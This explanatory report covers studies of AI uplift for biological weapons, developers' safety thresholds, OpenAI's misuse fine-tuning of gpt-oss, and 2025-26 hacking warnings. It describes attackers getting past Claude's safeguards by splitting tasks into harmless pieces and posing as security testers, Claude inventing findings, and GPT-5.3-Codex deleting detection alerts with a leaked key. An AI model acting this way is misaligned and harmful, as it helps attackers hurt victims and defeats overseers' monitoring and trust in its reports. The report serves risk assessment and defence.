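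Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee the day before. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that some steps in misusing biology require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Current models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He then made a forecast with four parts:

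- **Date:** the systems "we expect to see in 2-3 years", which means July 2025 to July 2026.
- **Event:** AI systems "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces".
- **Likelihood:** "a substantial risk", based on "a straightforward extrapolation" of current systems.
- **Condition:** "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

The condition makes the forecast harder to check. Guardrails can stop a model from answering without removing the underlying knowledge, and Anthropic was already adding them. If the public versions of models in 2026 refuse to help, that doesn't show that Amodei was wrong. A fair test would use a model without safeguards, either a version inside a lab or an open-weight model whose users have removed them. The forecast is also vague about likelihood. There can be a "substantial risk" of an event that never happens, so one outcome can't show whether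 the estimate was good. By 2025 developers were saying that their models might help people make biological weapons.

Anthropic's post gave the same time frame for a slightly different claim. The company worried that the risks might be "actualized in the next two to three years" and thought a timeline of five years or more was less likely. Read literally, that could mean an attack, whereas Amodei's testimony was about what models would be able to do. The testimony is the better prediction to score, since a model could have the ability without anyone using it.

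Amodei also said that malicious people could get around careful developers' safeguards by building their own model, stealing one, or adapting a powerful open-source one.

### Two trials of whether models help

In January 2024, two groups published the kind of study Anthropic had said it wanted. Both measured uplift by comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a role-playing exercise for the research organisation RAND, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). The 12 main teams, of three people each, planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model that RAND called LLM A, and one had a different model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

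Four experts scored the plans for biology and four scored them for operations, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scored 5 on one part and 1 on the other therefore got 2.2 rather than the average of 3.

OpenAI tested individuals, recruiting 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. Participants had five hours for five research tasks, and graders who did not know who had used the model scored each answer from 1 to 10. OpenAI based the tasks on unrelated processes so that no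 participant would learn how to make a weapon from start to finish, and it kept most of the tasks secret.

| Trial | Who had a model | Measure | Average difference from internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Teams with either model | Viability of plan (1 to 9) | −0.22 |
| RAND | Teams with LLM A | Viability of plan | +0.12 |
| RAND | Teams with LLM B | Viability of plan | −0.56 |
| OpenAI | Biologists | Accuracy (1 to 10) | +0.88 |
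| OpenAI | Biologists | Completeness (1 to 10) | +0.82 |
| OpenAI | Students | Accuracy | +0.25 |
| OpenAI | Students | Completeness | +0.41 |

None of these differences was statistically significant in the published analyses. RAND's overall result had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and reported no evidence that people with the model worked faster or found the tasks easier.

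The biologists may have gained more than the students because they knew what to ask, or because their version of GPT-4 answered everything. The trial cannot separate the two explanations. RAND's teams had only models with safeguards, and the teams using LLM A complained that it refused many questions.

RAND also tested three extra teams on one scenario. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams, despite having a language model. A team skilled at getting around safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to its careful reading of scientific papers. Also, only four experts scored that team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably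 mattered more than whether it had access to a model.

### What a null result can show

A null result (no statistically significant difference) rules out an effect only if the trial was large enough to detect it. RAND's published scores give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 for the difference in average score. This is decent evidence that these models did not improve the average plan by a full point or more, but it cannot exclude an improvement of half a point. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22, but 15 to 20 times is a closer estimate because the smallest detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

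OpenAI had more participants but ran many more comparisons. A test at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real effect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow up to 50 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92 per cent. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 for 50 comparisons.

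A stricter significance threshold makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people on each side, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. With the threshold at 0.001, the difference has to be roughly 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, which is very large for a study of people.

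OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. OpenAI would not have needed the correction if it had chosen total accuracy as its only test in advance, but choosing it after seeing the results would have been cherry-picking. However, OpenAI wanted the trial to serve as a tripwire, an early signal that a model calls for more caution, and it acknowledged that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. For that purpose, a consistent but uncertain gain among experts is a reason to run a larger trial rather than to feel reassured.

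Statistical significance also doesn't measure how much an effect matters. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a possible point of concern, and more people with GPT-4 reached it on almost every task, but the differences were again not significant. Nobody had established how many more people would have to reach that score to make an attack noticeably more likely. The scoring could hide useful help too, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones.

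Neither trial tested laboratory work, which may be the harder part. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. The experts judged even the best plan in the team's exercise less than satisfactory. RAND still said in its press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack. Walsh thought this might overstate what a study of planning could show. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

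The trials are consistent with Anthropic's warning, because Anthropic had also thought the effect was small in 2023 and its forecast was about later models. But the trials gave people who doubted the danger better evidence than anecdotes.

### The argument from marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, used the idea of marginal risk to examine the case against open weights. They accepted that developers cannot recall published weights or monitor how people use them. But they argued that this alone does not show how much harm a release adds. To find out, an analyst should take six steps:

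1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The fourth step depends on what the analyst compares the model with. A language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus may add little if the same information is on Wikipedia. An analyst who compares open weights with an API also needs to test the API's safeguards, since they can fail.

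Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They said that none of the six was enough to prove an added risk, but not that the studies were wrong. On biology, they cited the RAND and OpenAI trials as finding that models did not "significantly increase access to information". The increase was not statistically significant, but the trials were too small to show that it was negligible.

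The method can also weigh against release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for unskilled people, and users could adapt them to depict a particular person. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

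They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically. Attackers had long used other tools for this, there was no known case of criminals succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Under the sixth step, they said this judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. Even if the judgement was right in 2024, it could therefore stop being right as models improved.

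The method is still open to Bengio and colleagues' objection that small marginal risks add up, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each release makes a certain attack 5 per cent more likely than it was before, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet after 15 releases the attack is about twice as likely (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2019, when the small gap between its two largest GPT-2 models made it more willing to publish the largest.

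*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow, because users can later train the model further and weaken its safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

An analyst can meet part of this objection within the six steps, because Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with a hypothetical baseline. Comparing every new model with the tools available in, say, 2022 would measure the total increase. But comparing with today's tools suits a single developer deciding whether to release its own model, because withholding it prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already public. A government that sets rules for all developers can affect the whole series of releases,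 so it has more reason to use the fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues did not claim to settle either decision, and they noted that their method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

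## 2025: developers say their models may help make biological weapons

Between February and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each warned that one of their models might be able to help people make biological weapons, or might be close to being able to. None of them claimed to have proof. They were applying their existing safety policies, which called for stronger safeguards before anyone could be sure a model had this ability.

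### How a test result becomes a decision

These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording. The lower biology thresholds all cover models that could help people who are not weapons experts.

| Developer | Lower biology threshold in 2025 | What the developer must then do |
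|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon | Add stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Add safeguards before release, and secure the model during development |
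| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause extra harm on a severe scale | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company gets from test scores to a decision. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study. It then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

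OpenAI calls its lower threshold "High" and its upper threshold "Critical". A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached this level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

The committee has to use judgement, because no test score translates directly into "meaningful" help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. OpenAI defines the baseline more precisely, comparing every model with the tools available in 2021 so that small increases in risk cannot add up unnoticed.

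Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below each main threshold, to catch a model that might reach the main one before the next full round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the main one and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but if Google finds that the model is still far from the main threshold, it may just move the alert threshold.

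### Acting without proof

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in May, all its models had the ordinary set, ASL-2. If a new model was notably more capable, the company had to show that it was far enough below the capability threshold that ASL-2 was still adequate. Anthropic promised that if it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move to ASL-3.

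This rule makes developers responsible for showing that a model is safe. A developer that waited for proof of danger would need evidence that novices could make a weapon with the model, and nobody can safely run that experiment. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Leaving out safeguards that turn out to be needed could contribute to a mass killing, which is far worse than annoying biologists by refusing their honest questions.

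The drawback is that a warning issued under this rule is weaker evidence that the model is above the threshold. A developer that wants to be 95 per cent sure a model is below the threshold will add safeguards even if the model has only a 6 per cent chance of being above it. Someone who hears only that the company has switched on its protections against biological weapons could easily assume the chance is much higher.

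### If a rival has no safeguards

A developer's safeguards don't protect against misuse of a rival's model, and all three companies have at some point acknowledged this in their policies. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

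Google DeepMind considers other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The policy clause itself does not require Google to disclose that it has relied on this argument, or to stay ahead of the rival. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to an older policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that it might lower its own protections if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

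These clauses apply the marginal-risk argument to safeguards, but they could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to keep stricter safeguards than the rival, but an open-weight rival may in practice have none, so almost any protection would meet that promise. The remaining limit is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts its biology safeguards in the first group. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic commits to at least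 ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds regardless of what its competitors do.

### The warnings from February to August

In February 2025 OpenAI published a system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. In the card, OpenAI said several of its biology tests showed its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. In April, OpenAI said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. The two statements are compatible, since the April one is about the present and the February one is about the near future. But OpenAI gave no date or probability, and OpenAI itself would decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

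In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Anterola and colleagues describe the decision as provisional and precautionary. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but had not concluded that it was. In the company's own trial, people who planned how to obtain a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. That is a much larger gap than RAND or OpenAI had found in their 2024 trials, but like them, this trial tested written plans and not laboratory work.

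The ASL-3 protections include classifiers (separate AI filters that check for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to come from a widely shared trick for defeating the filters than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the requirement just before it first had to meet it.

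In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as having reached its own High threshold in biology, also as a precaution. When GPT-5 followed in August, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold, but still treated it as High.

Google's warning was the mildest. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which meant only that the model might be getting close to the main threshold. In November Google judged that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the main threshold.

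### OpenAI trains its own model for misuse

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, a team at OpenAI tried to make the larger of the model's two versions as dangerous as they could, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the wrong test, because a determined attacker would train the refusals away. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained an open-weight model as this attacker would, using OpenAI's best methods.

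They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not decline. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

They compared the result with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what someone might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Some of the biology tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

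| Compared with | Biology results of gpt-oss after misuse training |
|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on average on SecureBio's four |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly better on a test about laboratory protocols; about 3 to 5 points better on average on SecureBio's tests |
| Kimi K2 | About equal on practical knowledge that is rarely written down |
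| All three open-weight models | Clearly better on a new troubleshooting test; no clear difference on long written answers |
| Human experts | Better on long written answers, worse at finding faults in protocols |

The model's hacking ability improved very little. It still scored below o3 on every test and, like all the models tested, solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

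OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology in its original training by filtering out hazardous material and roughly halving the share of some biology data. Halving the data made no visible difference. The closed model o4-mini, trained without that cut, scored about the same.

Two results supported release. The misuse-trained model was generally weaker than o3, so OpenAI placed it below High. Other open-weight models already performed almost as well, so Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, though they accepted that gpt-oss might slightly increase what attackers could do in biology.

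Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, but this does little to weaken the argument from marginal risk, because it probably led them to overstate the model's lead over other open-weight models. However, they compared gpt-oss with the models of mid-2025, whereas the High threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. They acknowledged that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical in small steps.

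The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI itself had decided that o3 was below High, and the two models were about equal on SecureBio's tests. The comparison left out ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had begun treating as High less than three weeks earlier. The study also did not really test the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, and did not try putting back the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out. People with the weights can keep looking for better methods for as long as they like.

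Even so, the study gave outsiders much more to judge than a refusal rate would have. It tested the model that attackers could make, which is the relevant one once the weights are public.

### Exams and laboratories

Independent researchers were meanwhile finding that models did better than expected on exams and worse than expected at helping people in a laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22 per cent on questions chosen for their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. If o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold, a model could outscore most experts on this test without reaching that threshold.

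The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on this test. Most expected it after 2030. The institute found that o3 had already done so in April 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI reached that level. Because o3 had already reached it, experts who stood by those answers should have raised their estimate to the higher figure.

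The test also gives a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread. It was one of the four SecureBio tests on which the version of gpt-oss trained for misuse averaged about the same as o3. By that average, an open-weight model lagged a leading closed model by less than four months.

Models also help novices on biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave beginners several, including the virology one. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with language models. The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but that appears to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

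In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in an equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The main measure was whether they completed, with harmless materials, three tasks that together model virus production: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

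The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet. The models included the Opus 4 series, and the researchers used versions without the safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
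| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters: all three tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Result: all three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Result: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

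The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

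The trial is still the best public evidence on whether models reach the thresholds, because earlier hands-on studies were small or short. It suggests that in mid-2025 a novice with a leading model was still very likely to fail at this work. The trial leaves out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but it also leaves out people with more training, who can spot a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

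### Scoring the 2023 forecast

In 2023, Amodei forecast a substantial risk that unguarded AI could supply every missing piece of a biological attack between July 2025 and July 2026. He was about right on when developers would start to take the danger seriously. Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months before that period began, and OpenAI first rated a model High in the first month of the period.

Both companies acted on the possibility that their models had the predicted ability, so the ratings do not show that the models had it. In the laboratory trial, models still gave beginners wrong sequences and materials, which is evidence against the ability in the first weeks of the period. The trial does not show what the much stronger models released in the following year could do. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026, with three months of the period left, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard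 to be confident" whether a model passed even its lower biology threshold. The forecast of a growing risk has held up well, but nobody has publicly shown that a model can supply every missing piece.

### Biology thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their leading models as having passed the lower threshold. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability. The harder question now is whether models can help experts create new and worse biological weapons.

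The "cannot rule it out" standard is becoming harder to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible", as Zhang reports. In April it admitted that, on a literal reading of the threshold, many models already gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons. It considered that reading too broad and concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold.

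In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold. A model now meets it if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19 without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic compares this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The new wording describes the danger more precisely than the old wording, which could have covered ordinary help with research. But Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet just as its models were arguably meeting the old one, and outsiders still have no agreed test for the new one.

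OpenAI says its tests of GPT-5.5 rule out the Critical level, though Anterola and colleagues point out that the company has not published a way to measure that level in biology. Google has added a lower tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that are significant but less than severe.

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the three companies' wording with a common threshold based on expected harm, defined as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. They proposed a minimum standard for hacking but found too little evidence to set a number for biology.

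Better laboratory evidence could also become outdated quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, notes that the need for practical laboratory work is still a barrier to turning digital advice into real ability, but that automated laboratories could lower this barrier and may already be starting to.

Open-weight models remain the largest gap. In November 2026 the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI wrote in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They recommended that developers planning to publish a model's weights act at lower levels of capability, because safeguards cannot be added after release.

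## August 2025 to March 2026: warnings about hacking

In the second half of 2025, developers' warnings turned from biology to hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Companies pay security staff to break into their own systems, and maintainers have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that refuses all such requests is of little use to them. Developers can also test hacking from start to finish more easily than biology.

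Developers also reported real misuse. In August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which files to steal and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom.

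In October, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) declared an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 per cent of the Cybench hacking puzzles when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9 per cent for a model released in February. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. This separates defence from attack only partly, since attackers also need to find flaws.

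### A spying campaign run largely by Claude

On 13 November Anthropic disclosed that a group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

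Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operators chose a target and entered it into software they had built around Claude. The software split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless and gave them to several copies of the model. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

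People approved the main steps, such as exploiting a flaw or taking data out of the network. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human review took two to ten minutes. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the work to Claude, but its two accounts differ on which work this covers. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work and bases the estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests. A shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign, with perhaps four to six important human decisions in each attack. Neither shows the calculation. The summary originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, "often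 multiple per second".

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that investigates misuse, said that people had built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part of the system. The 80 to 90 per cent figure seems to leave that work out. Klein also estimated that, without AI, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is more useful because it compares the work with and without AI, but outsiders cannot check it either.

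### What Anthropic left out

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These traces, such as web domains and the hashes of malicious files, help other organisations find the same attackers in their own networks. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the ready-made hacking tools Claude had operated or print the attackers' prompts.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and said existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators of compromise in its October report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but said outsiders still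 did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often people had to step in.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with the company. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic had not helped defenders. But indicators, whether shared privately or published, can't support the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because an indicator such as a web domain can show only that an intruder was there. Only the logs of the operators' sessions could show how much of the work Claude did.

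Some critics doubted the story itself. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. However, Anthropic's report does not call for limits on open models, and the spies used a closed one. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security executive Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had described the attackers' tricks but had not released the prompts, so nobody could test whether those tricks were enough.

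None of these critics produced evidence that the campaign had not happened. Their best objections concern how much Claude contributed to it.

### Misuse reports and capability warnings

Unlike a capability warning, which concerns what a model could do, a misuse report describes what particular people did with a model that was already available. The November report provides some evidence about whether someone with bad intentions will get past the safeguards and find a vulnerable target, which capability tests don't measure. But it has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the spies could have broken into the same organisations using ordinary tools and more staff.

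Anthropic also warned, based on the case, that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group behind it was well funded and had built its own software. The August report contains a better example of AI helping an unskilled person, though on a smaller scale. A criminal with only basic coding skills relied on Claude to write ransomware, then sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200.

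### OpenAI's first "High" rating for hacking

OpenAI's warnings that winter were about what its models might soon be able to do. In November 2025 it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below its "High" threshold for hacking, but expected models to cross it "in the near future". On 10 December, its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company would plan as though each new model could reach High. Its main evidence was performance on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November.

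Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High for cybersecurity. As with its biology ratings, the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out this uncertainty and called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says a model must pass a preset score on each of three tests before the company considers it High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three.

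| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Solve professional-level puzzles | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit known flaws in web applications without seeing their source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range | Complete attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The company tests consistency with CVE-Bench, on which the new model scored only three points higher. The new model improved much more on the cyber range, but OpenAI counted a scenario there as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass such a scenario about 81 per cent of the time. The range therefore shows which attacks the model can carry out, but gives little evidence of how reliably it can do so.

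One scenario tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could avoid detection. The model set off too many alarms, then found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed the scenario. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security lab Irregular. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, but these results do not show that the model could attack well-defended targets.

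The definition of High had also changed. In December, OpenAI said High included models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The February definition required a model to remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Anyone scoring the December forecast has to decide which definition to use.

### Vetted access for defenders

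On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI launched a programme for defenders, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, so the company decided to base access partly on who was asking.

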